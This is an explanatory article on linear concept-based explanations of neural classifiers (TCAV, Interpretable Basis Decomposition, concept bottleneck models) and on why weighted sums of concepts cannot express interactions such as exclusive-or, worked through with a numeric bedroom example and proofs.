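# Limits of linear concept explanations: conjunctions, exclusive-or and interactions between concepts

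## Explaining a classifier's decision as a weighted sum of concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as "bed", "striped" or "bone spur". Many other methods in explainable artificial intelligence describe a decision through the model's raw inputs instead. For an image classifier, those inputs are pixels, and the explanation is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the result. The map shows where the evidence is in one image, but the viewer has to work out what the evidence is. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested saliency maps with 50 online workers. The workers correctly identified which of two concepts mattered more to a network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

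Concept-based methods explain a classifier's decision with a short list of named properties, each with a number. Most of them multiply each concept's score by a weight, then add the results and a constant to get the class score. Such a linear concept explanation is easy to read, but a weighted sum can reproduce only some of the rules that a classifier might follow. For instance, it cannot express "exactly one of these two concepts". Some researchers have responded with non-linear concept detectors, logical rules and terms for interactions between concepts, while others defend the plain sum.

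### Concepts, activations and directions

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers from its input. This vector is the image's activation at that layer. The final layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a fixed formula turns logits into probabilities. For a single yes/no class, the formula is the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of one half. With many classes, the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

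*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning comes from a human. A concept such as "bed" may not correspond to any single entry of an activation, so researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to distinguish the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation $a$ by a weight in $v$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and classifies the concept as present when the total $v \cdot a + b$ is above zero.

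The points where this total equals zero form a flat boundary in activation space. The weight vector $v$, called the concept direction or concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the side where the concept is present. Moving an activation along $v$ raises the probe's score for the concept.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that an accurate probe shows only that the activation contains information about a concept. The network may not use that information to make its prediction.

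### A bedroom in numbers

Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph shows a bedroom, and suppose its logit depends on two concept scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{logit} = 4 \times \text{bed} + 1.5 \times \text{lamp} - 3$$

A photograph scores 0.9 for "bed" and 0.6 for "lamp". The bed contributes 3.6, the lamp contributes 0.9 and the constant subtracts 3, which leaves a logit of 1.5. The sigmoid turns this into a probability of about 0.82, so the classifier labels the photograph "bedroom". The explanation consists of these three contributions, which add up to the logit. A reader can therefore see that the bed supplied four fifths of the positive evidence and can work out the result without it. The constant sets how much positive evidence is required for that label.

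Few networks compute their logits from two concept scores. The three methods below, from 2017 to 2020, derive numbers like these from real networks in different ways.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for networks that are already trained. An analyst takes four steps to measure how much "striped" matters to the class "zebra".

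1. Collect a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network, record their activations at a chosen layer $l$, and train a linear probe to separate them. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept direction $v_C$.
3. Take an image $x$ of a zebra with activation $f_l(x)$. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the remainder of the network, from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$. Compute the directional derivative

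$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C,$$

   which is the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activation takes a very small step towards "striped".
4. Repeat this for all zebra images and report the share for which $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ is positive.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that for 90% of zebra images, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The score depends only on the sign of the derivative, not its size. In the bedroom example, the derivative is 4 towards "bed" and 1.5 towards "lamp" for every photograph, so both concepts get the highest possible score of 1, even though "bed" has almost three times the weight. At earlier layers of a real network, the gradient changes from image to image, so the score is more informative.

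Training the probe on any set of images yields a direction, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test removed it. "Striped" was the most important concept in all the runs that passed.

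They also checked the method against an approximate ground truth. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, and measured how well each network did on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores followed this measure closely for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes whose results they report. The experiment supports using TCAV to gauge how much one concept matters relative to another. It did not test how concepts combine, and TCAV has no step that combines them. Each concept gets its own score, and the scores do not add up to a logit.

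### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

A method that does add up appeared in 2018. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the fact that the last layer of many image networks is itself a weighted sum. If $a$ is the activation just before that layer, the logit of class $k$ is

$$h_k(a) = w_k^\top a + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the class weight vector. Its entries refer to unnamed numbers in the activation, so Zhou and colleagues rewrite it in terms of concept directions $q_1, \dots, q_n$:

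$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r.$$

The coefficients $s_i$ come from a least-squares fit that makes the leftover vector $r$, the residual, as short as possible. Putting this expression back into the logit gives

$$h_k(a) = s_1 q_1^\top a + \dots + s_n q_n^\top a + r^\top a + b_k.$$

Each term $s_i q_i^\top a$ is the contribution of one concept to the decision on one image.

To illustrate the residual, suppose the bedroom classifier's activation has a third entry that matches no concept in the dictionary. The photograph's activation is (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), the class weights are (4, 1.5, 1), and the constant is −3 as before. The direction for "bed" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "lamp" is (0, 1, 0). The fit gives coefficients of 4 and 1.5 and a residual of (0, 0, 1). The logit is now 3.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.0. The residual contributes 0.5, a quarter of the final score, which no concept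 in the dictionary accounts for.

In practice the concept directions overlap, and the dictionary is much larger. Zhou and colleagues trained probes for 660 objects and parts of objects on about 30,000 labelled images. For each class, they repeatedly add the concept that shortens the residual most. They allow only positive coefficients because, they argue, people find "not a sofa" harder to interpret than "sofa". For one photograph that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the residual contributed 40.2%.

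The residual takes up whatever the concepts miss, so the sum is exact even when the named concepts explain very little. For a scene classifier with the ResNet-50 architecture, the residual averaged 65.9% across explanations, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lay outside their 660 concepts. They add that a larger dictionary might not help, since a decision may depend on visual features for which people have no concept.

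Online raters found these explanations more reasonable, on average, than saliency maps or explanations built from single labelled neurons. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a survey chapter, observes that TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition both obtain their concept directions by training a linear classifier on activations. TCAV works at any layer and uses a derivative to measure a concept's importance, while Interpretable Basis Decomposition works just before the logits and uses the directions as components of the class weights.

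### Concept bottleneck models

Both methods explain a network trained without concept labels, so they depend on the network having learned the concepts by itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead use concept labels to train the network. Their model has the form $f(g(x))$, where a network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image and a second part $f$, the head, predicts the class from those concepts alone. Researchers had used such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn a modern network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to one unit per concept and adding a training term that makes each unit match its concept.

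"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training a concept predictor and the head that predicts the task label from the concepts. Independent training uses the true concept labels as the head's inputs. Sequential training trains the concept predictor first, then trains the head on its predictions. Joint training trains both together, with a setting that balances concept accuracy against task accuracy.

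If the head is linear, as in the bedroom formula, the model's own computation is a linear concept explanation, so there is no need to fit a separate one. Users can also intervene by changing the concept scores. If a user sees that the supposed bed is a sofa and changes the bed score from 0.9 to 0, the logit falls from 1.5 to −2.1 and the probability falls to about 0.11, so the classifier's output changes to "not a bedroom".

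Koh and colleagues used a linear head to predict 200 bird species from 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test images, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy only modestly. Its concept predictions were wrong about 3% of the time, against 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network. This suggests that a network trained without concept labels does not always represent concepts in a form that a linear probe can recover.

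In the same paper, Koh and colleagues trained a different head for a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts. This head was a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. A concept bottleneck model therefore does not have to be linear in its concepts, although most of its successors have been.

### Additive explanations in 2026

Most interpretability work still computes the output as a weighted sum of concepts, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), with a few exceptions such as models that first transform each concept separately. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) says the same of concept bottleneck models and adds that the linear layer limits their performance. It also cites a ten-class model whose sums are hard to read because each class uses about 50 concepts.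 *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shortens the sum with a sparse linear head, trained with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) uses a dense head and splits each class score into signed concept contributions and a constant.

Even when a weighted sum is exact, its weights need careful interpretation. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) uses a linear map to predict pain levels in sheep from the states of their facial regions, and the map's weights serve as an explanation of the whole model. Because the scores for the states of one region always sum to one, adding the same amount to all of that region's weights shifts every logit equally, and changing the constant can cancel the shift. So only the differences between weights within a region have a fixed meaning.

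The choice of a reference point matters too. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps a linear head and measures each contribution against an average image:

$$\text{logit of the average image} + \sum_j W_{yj}\,(p_j - \bar p_j),$$

where $W_{yj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $y$, $p_j$ is the predicted probability of the concept and $\bar p_j$ is its average over the training images. If the average photograph in the bedroom example scores 0.2 for "bed" and 0.3 for "lamp", its logit is −1.75. The photograph above then owes 2.8 to its bed and 0.45 to its lamp. The total is still 1.5, but the lamp's contribution has halved.

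With this reference point, an absent concept can count in favour of a class, because its probability is below average and a negative weight times a negative difference is positive. Park's explanation of one Rose-breasted Grosbeak, a North American songbird, begins with two such absences, a solid pattern on the belly and one on the breast. Zhou and colleagues had ruled out negative coefficients to keep explanations readable. Park's example suggests that this choice can exclude useful evidence, since a species may differ from others by what it lacks. The decomposition is exact for the expected logit. The probability that Park's model outputs is an average over many sampled sets of concepts, so it cannot be calculated from the expected logit alone.

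Additive concept accounts have also reached language models. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes text by filling in masked words and word fragments (tokens). Between the body of the network and its output layer they placed a concept module. The module takes the activation $h$ at each position and writes it as

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

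The term $\hat k$ is a sum of learned vectors for labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The term $\hat u$ is a similar sum over concepts that the model learned without labels, three times as many, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token $y$ splits exactly:

$$\text{logit}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat k \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat u \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

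where $W_y$ holds the output layer's weights for that token. The first term splits further into one number per labelled concept. This is the algebra of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, with the difference that Madsen and colleagues trained the concept vectors together with the rest of the model.

On average, the two concept terms accounted for 0.876 of the total size of the three terms. This is far higher than the coverage of the 660 visual concepts for scenes, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.876 includes the concepts without labels, so it does not mean that named concepts explain 88% of the model's output. Madsen and colleagues could have reached a value of 1 by deleting the residual, but they kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

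### Three meanings of "linear"

Critics and defenders of these methods often use "linear" to mean different things. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) identifies three assumptions that can fail separately.

*Detection* is linear if a flat boundary in activation space separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Kim and colleagues use "linear" in this sense when they call TCAV a "linear interpretability method". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili doubt that such a boundary exists in early layers, where features may not yet be abstract enough, or in late layers, where the network has mixed concepts into higher-level ones. The obvious remedy is to use a non-linear probe.

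The *combination* of concepts is linear if the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores. Raising one concept's score by one unit then changes the class score by a fixed amount, whatever the other concepts' scores are.

A *first-order approximation* replaces a curved function by its slope at one point. TCAV relies on it whenever non-linear layers lie between the chosen layer and the logit. Zhou and colleagues use it as well when the part of the network after the explained layer has several layers: they decompose an averaged gradient in place of a fixed weight vector, so every image gets its own decomposition. For small steps of size $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ along two concept directions, the approximation reads

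$$h(a + \epsilon_1 v_1 + \epsilon_2 v_2) \approx h(a) + \epsilon_1 \nabla h(a) \cdot v_1 + \epsilon_2 \nabla h(a) \cdot v_2.$$

Any smooth network is approximately additive when the changes $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ to two concepts are small. A joint effect of the two concepts appears in a term in $\epsilon_1 \epsilon_2$, which the gradient leaves out.

Slopes can also mislead about a single concept. Suppose the bedroom network caps the bed's contribution at 3, so that raising the bed score above 0.75 has no further effect. At a score of 0.9, the slope towards "bed" is zero, and TCAV does not count the photograph as positive. Yet removing the bed would lower the network's output by 3 points and reverse the decision. Madsen and colleagues point out that gradients measure sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, while people usually want to know what happens when a feature is removed.

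| Method | Detection of a concept | Combination of concepts | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Linear probe at any layer | None; one score per concept | Always |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Linear probe before the final layers | Weighted sum plus residual | Only if several layers follow |
| Concept bottleneck model, linear head | Network trained on concept labels | Weighted sum plus constant | None |
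| Steerling-8B | Trained concept module | Weighted sum plus residual | None for concepts |

In practice, one of these assumptions can hold without the others. The knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues combines its concepts non-linearly and needs no gradient. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head can detect "bed" with a deep, highly non-linear network and then only multiply the result by a weight, such as 4. Better detection therefore does not expand the set of rules that a linear head can represent. Even with error-free scores for two concepts, no weighted sum reproduces their exclusive-or.

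## Why a weighted sum of concepts is read as "and"

If an explanation of a bedroom photograph lists "bed" and "lamp" with positive weights, a reader can easily conclude that a bedroom is a room with a bed *and* a lamp. This reading treats the class as a conjunctive rule, which holds only when all its conditions hold. The arithmetic partly supports it, because each concept with a positive weight raises the score, and images with all of these concepts score highest.

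In the formula logit = 4 × bed + 1.5 × lamp − 3, a photograph that fully shows both concepts gets the maximum of 2.5. But a photograph with a bed and no lamp gets 1, which is also above zero, so the classifier labels it "bedroom" too. The sum acts as AND only if the required score is so high that no concept can be missing.

### Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities

Probability theory offers a better argument for the AND reading. If two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

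$$\log(p_1 p_2) = \log p_1 + \log p_2.$$

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) explains why adding word vectors can work like "and". It studies Skip-gram, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. The vectors relate logarithmically to probabilities, so adding two of them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities of their contexts. A word then gets a high probability only if both vectors assign it one, and the paper describes the product as working like "the AND function". This is why the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" can be close to the vector for "Volga River".

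Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, outline a proof by Allen and Hospedales. Suppose a word $w$ means "$w_1$ and $w_2$" in the sense that

$$p(w \mid c) = p(w_1 \mid c)\,p(w_2 \mid c) \quad\text{and}\quad p(w) = p(w_1)\,p(w_2)$$

for every context word $c$. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)} = \log\frac{p(w_1 \mid c)}{p(w_1)} + \log\frac{p(w_2 \mid c)}{p(w_2)}.$$

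Each term measures how much more often a word occurs near $c$ than chance would predict. If each term equals the dot product of its word's vector with a vector for $c$, the vector for $w$ must be the sum of the other two words' vectors.

AND is a premise of this proof, in the form of the two products. For OR, Naito and colleagues start instead from $p(w \mid c) = p(w_1 \mid c) + p(w_2 \mid c)$ and find that the vector for $w$ is approximately an average of the two words' vectors, weighted by how common each word is. Their example is "case", which can mean "box" or "instance". If the two words are equally common, this average is exactly half the sum. The AND and OR vectors then differ only in length, so comparing only their directions cannot distinguish them.

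Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, apply the same algebra to generating images. For each concept, they train a network that assigns a low energy $E$ to images that show the concept. An image's probability is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so adding energies multiplies probabilities. On rendered scenes, a model for position alone put the object in the right place 98.4% of the time but got its colour right only 20.1% of the time. Adding the energy for colour changed these figures to 80.1% and 81.3%. For OR, they add the probabilities instead. If both models have the same normalising constant, this gives a combined energy of $-\log(e^{-E_1} + e^{-E_2})$, which is not a weighted sum of the two energies.

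These results concern sums of log-probabilities, whereas a linear concept explanation usually adds weighted concept scores between 0 and 1. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so one failed condition can outweigh everything else. In an ordinary weighted sum, a missing concept lowers the total by at most its weight, and other concepts can make up for it. Suppose one image has concept probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and another has 0.45 and 0.45. With both weights equal to 1, the first image has the higher sum, 1.00 against 0.90. But if the concepts are independent, the probability that both are present is about 0.01 in the first image and 0.20 in the second.

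Even a sum of energies is not a strict AND. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) adds two energy functions trained on separate sets of points in a plane. No location is ideal for both, so a strict AND would rule out every location, but the samples settle on a ring of compromise locations between the two sets.

### One set of weights, several rules

To turn a weighted sum into a yes/no decision, a classifier compares it with a cut-off. Take two yes/no concepts, A and B, each with a weight of 1:

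| A | B | Sum | Sum above 1.5 | Sum above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND, and the fifth is the truth table of OR. The weights are the same for both. If the classifier compares its total with zero, as in the bedroom formula, the cut-off appears as a constant of −1.5 for AND or −0.5 for OR.

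With more concepts, cut-offs between those for OR and AND give rules of the form "at least $m$ of $n$". For example, five concepts with weights of 1 and a cut-off of 2.5 give "at least three of the five". Of the 32 possible combinations of five yes/no concepts, one satisfies AND, 16 satisfy "at least three" and 31 satisfy OR.

Unequal weights work in the same way. Keeping the bedroom weights at 4 and 1.5 and changing only the constant gives three different rules:

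| Constant | Logit, bed only | Logit, lamp only | Logit, both | Rule for "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | −3.5 | 0.5 | Bed and lamp |
| −3 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | Bed, with or without a lamp |
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Bed or lamp |

When neither concept is present, the logit equals the constant, so the answer is "no" in every row. A negative weight allows rules that contain "not". For example, bed − sofa with a cut-off of 0.5 gives "bed and not sofa".

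Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object that most concept methods report how strongly a concept relates to a class without showing whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for it. A concept is necessary if every input in the class has it, and sufficient if every input that has it belongs to the class. In a sum of yes/no concepts with positive weights, a concept is sufficient if its weight alone exceeds the cut-off, and necessary if all the other weights together do not. Under AND every concept is necessary, and under OR every concept is sufficient. Under "at least three of five", no concept is necessary or sufficient. With a constant of −3, the bed is both necessary and sufficient, and the lamp is neither.

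*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Cingillioglu and Russo, who restricted the constant of an ordinary artificial neuron so that the neuron computes either AND or OR.

### Explanations without the constant

If an explanation lists weights without the constant, a reader therefore cannot tell AND from OR. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a concept bottleneck model that also weights logical combinations of concepts. The paper's printed formulas for two bird species list terms such as −0.524 for a rufous forehead, but no constant. A reader can see which terms count for or against a species, but not how many an image needs to be classified as that species.

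In a classifier with many classes, the constant of one class is also not enough to tell whether its sum acts as "and" or "or", because the cut-off is the score of the strongest rival class. If the score for "bedroom" is bed + lamp, where each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and "living room" scores 1.5 for a photograph, the photograph needs both a bed and a lamp to count as a bedroom. If "living room" scores 0.5, a bed or a lamp alone is enough.

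The constant also depends on how the scores are coded. If a concept score runs from −1 for "absent" to +1 for "present", the same bedroom classifier has weights of 2 and 0.75 and a constant of −0.25. The sheep-pain model showed a related ambiguity. Amounts can move between its terms without changing any prediction, and Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, find this in additive models generally. A reader therefore needs the weights, the constant and the meaning of a zero score to recover the rule.

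Methods that divide a single prediction among its inputs can hide the same difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies two common methods to the function $f = x_1 x_2$, which equals AND when the inputs are 0 or 1, and compares the input (1, 1) with the reference point (0, 0). The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and integrated gradients add up the function's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. Both methods give each feature a contribution of 1/2.

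The same calculations for OR, written as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, also give 1/2 and 1/2, so the two explanations are identical. They differ when the reference point is (1, 0). In that case, $x_2$ gets all the credit for AND but none for OR, because OR's output was already "yes" before $x_2$ changed.

Removing either feature from (1, 1) also distinguishes the rules, because it changes the answer under AND but not under OR. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) gives the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing" as an example of OR. In the pattern it describes, the adjectives' shared negative effect disappears only when both are masked. The sentence joins the adjectives with "and", but either one is enough to produce that effect on the classifier.

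### Measuring an interaction

An interaction is the part of the joint effect of several concepts that is not the sum of their separate effects. For two yes/no concepts and an output $f$, the interaction contrast measures it:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

Epidemiologists use this formula for pairs of risk factors. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* also gives it as a difference between differences, $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$. This is the effect of the first factor when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent.

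| Rule | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The weights and the constant cancel in any weighted sum, leaving a contrast of 0. So no weighted sum can output the 0s and 1s of AND directly. But AND is linearly separable, which means that a weighted sum with a cut-off reproduces it exactly. The cut-off creates the interaction by turning the different sums 0 and 1 into the same answer.

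This matters for a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a classifier. If the four combinations of A and B are equally common, a weighted sum fitted to AND by least squares has weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and a constant of −1/4. A weighted sum fitted to OR has the same weights and a constant of +1/4. For XOR both weights are zero, so the surrogate would make it look as if neither concept matters.

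### The same data with and without an interaction

The contrast depends on the scale of the output. In the bedroom classifier, the logit is a weighted sum, so its contrast is zero. The contrast is not zero for the probability of "bedroom" or for its natural logarithm, the log-probability:

| Bed | Lamp | Logit (log-odds) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | −3.049 |
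| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.182 | −1.701 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 | −0.079 |
| **Contrast** | | **0** | **+0.058** | **−1.11** |

Adding a lamp raises the probability of "bedroom" by 13.5 percentage points without a bed and by 19.3 points with one, so the lamp seems to matter more when a bed is present. In relative terms it matters less, because it multiplies the probability by 3.8 without a bed and by only 1.3 with one. The odds, which are the probability of "bedroom" divided by the probability of "not bedroom", rise by a factor of about 4.5 in both cases. The same classifier therefore shows a positive interaction in percentage points, a negative one in probability ratios and none in odds ratios.

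The same reversal can occur in real data, as in the lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The contrast is +2.99 percentage points, so the joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects. On the ratio scale, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects simply multiplied, exposure to both would raise the risk by a factor of about 53. The actual factor is 41, so the interaction is negative on this scale.

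VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. A finding that two concepts interact therefore means little until the scale is known. For deciding whom to help first, they favour risk differences, because these reflect the number of cases. For example, removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the risk ratios suggest starting with non-smokers' homes. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on at least two scales if the right one is uncertain.

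### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Certain probabilistic versions of AND and OR are exactly additive, each on its own scale. Perreault and colleagues build a network from units of this kind, which other researchers often call noisy-AND and noisy-OR. With $c_j$ as the probability that concept $j$ is present, and leaving out negated concepts, the formulas are

$$p_{\text{AND}} = a \prod_j \bigl(1 - A_j(1 - c_j)\bigr), \qquad p_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1 - o)\prod_j (1 - O_j c_j).$$

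The weight $A_j$ is the probability that concept $j$ is necessary, and $O_j$ is the probability that it is sufficient. The constants $a$ and $o$ allow for conditions missing from the data. If a model has to recognise green balls without information about colour, $a$ is the probability that a ball is green. The constant $o$ is the probability that some unobserved cause produces the result when no observed cause does.

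Suppose there are two yes/no concepts, all four weights are 0.9, and nothing relevant is missing, so $a = 1$ and $o = 0$. Noisy-AND then gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for zero, one and two concepts. Noisy-OR gives 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Logarithms to base 10 turn both into sums:

$$\log_{10} p_{\text{AND}} = A + B - 2, \qquad -\log_{10}(1 - p_{\text{OR}}) = A + B.$$

The argument from probability theory is correct that a sum of log-probabilities with weights of 1 and 1 expresses AND. But a sum with the same weights on the scale of $-\log(1-p)$ expresses OR just as well, because each present concept multiplies the probability that the class is absent by the same factor.

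Classifiers usually add their concepts on the log-odds scale, which combines the two:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log p - \log(1-p).$$

When $p$ is close to 0, the second term is almost zero, and each concept multiplies the probability of the class by a nearly fixed factor, as in noisy-AND. When $p$ is close to 1, the first term is almost zero, and each concept multiplies $1-p$, the probability that the class is absent, by a nearly fixed factor, as in noisy-OR. The same weights can therefore resemble either rule, depending on how much evidence the image already contains.

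### When the direction of an effect reverses

Šimkovic and Träuble (2021), in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, use measurement theory to explain which interactions a change of scale can remove. The output can be plotted against one factor, with a separate line for each value of the other. Some monotone (order-preserving) transformation makes the effects additive if and only if these lines do not cross.

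Strict AND is an exception to this result. Its lines do not cross, but its output is 0 in three of the four cases. Any strictly increasing function $g$ maps those three outputs to the same value, which leaves a contrast of $g(1) - g(0)$, which is always positive. Noisy-AND avoids the problem because each concept changes the output whether or not the other is present. A cut-off can produce strict AND because it is not strictly increasing and can give different sums the same output.

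For XOR, a strictly increasing $g$ gives a contrast of

$$g(0) - g(1) - g(1) + g(0) = -2\,[g(1) - g(0)],$$

which is always negative. Softening the rule does not help. Whatever the exact probabilities, adding A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, and an increasing function preserves both directions. A cut-off cannot produce XOR either, because no weighted sum separates its "yes" cases from its "no" cases.

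VanderWeele and Knol call a reversal of this kind a qualitative or crossover interaction and note that it does not depend on the scale. Their example is a breast cancer trial that compared treatment with and without the drug tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, a larger share of those treated without tamoxifen were free of disease after three years. In all other groups, treatment with tamoxifen did better. A weighted sum of age, receptor level and treatment would give tamoxifen a single weight, and its sign would be wrong either for the younger patients with low receptor levels or for everyone else.

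The AND reading is therefore too narrow, but a weighted sum does impose a restriction. Consider any output of the form

$$f(x) = g(b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n),$$

where $g$ never decreases; it may be a sigmoid, a logarithm of the sigmoid or a cut-off. Concepts accumulate: each adds to the total or subtracts from it, and the constant and $g$ determine how much evidence is enough. The size of one concept's effect on $f$ can depend on the other concepts, and the effect can even disappear. Its direction cannot: if $w_i$ is positive, adding concept $i$ never lowers $f$, whatever else the image contains.

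## Exclusive-or and other rules that no weighted sum can express

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two conditions is true. Suppose a classifier accepts rooms with either a bed or a sofa but rejects rooms with both or neither. Adding a bed to an empty room gets it accepted, but adding one to a room with a sofa gets it rejected. A weighted sum cannot express this rule because the bed has a single weight, which moves the score in the same direction whether or not the room has a sofa.

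To prove that no weighted sum can work, let A and B be yes/no concepts with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. The constant is $b$, and the answer is "yes" when the total is above zero. XOR then imposes four conditions:

| A | B | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | $b \le 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | No | $w_A + w_B + b \le 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | $w_A + b > 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | $w_B + b > 0$ |

Adding the two "no" conditions gives $w_A + w_B + 2b \le 0$, and adding the two "yes" conditions gives $w_A + w_B + 2b > 0$. No values of $w_A$, $w_B$ and $b$ satisfy both, so XOR is not linearly separable. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights are trained, so more data or better concept scores cannot help. But a weighted sum can satisfy any three of the four conditions. For example, OR gives the right answer except when both concepts are present.

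This limit is well known from the early history of neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a learning machine that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and XOR is the smallest case of one of these limits. Many people later blamed the book for a decline in neural network research, but Minsky and Papert rejected this explanation.

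A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. An image classifier with many layers can therefore follow an XOR rule that a weighted sum of the same concepts cannot describe.

### Counting and parity

XOR extends to more than two concepts either as exact counting ("exactly one of these five concepts is present") or as parity ("an odd number of these concepts are present"). A single argument applies to both and to every other rule that depends only on how many concepts are present.

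Suppose a weighted sum reproduces a rule that treats all concepts alike. Swapping the weights among the concepts then gives another sum that reproduces the rule. The average of all these sums does too, because an average of positive totals is positive and an average of totals at or below zero is at or below zero. In the averaged sum every concept has the same weight $w$, so with $m$ concepts present the total is $wm + b$. This is a straight line in $m$ and crosses zero at most once, so the rule's answer can change at most once as the number of concepts present rises.

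| Rule over five concepts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Changes | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Exactly one | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 2 | No |
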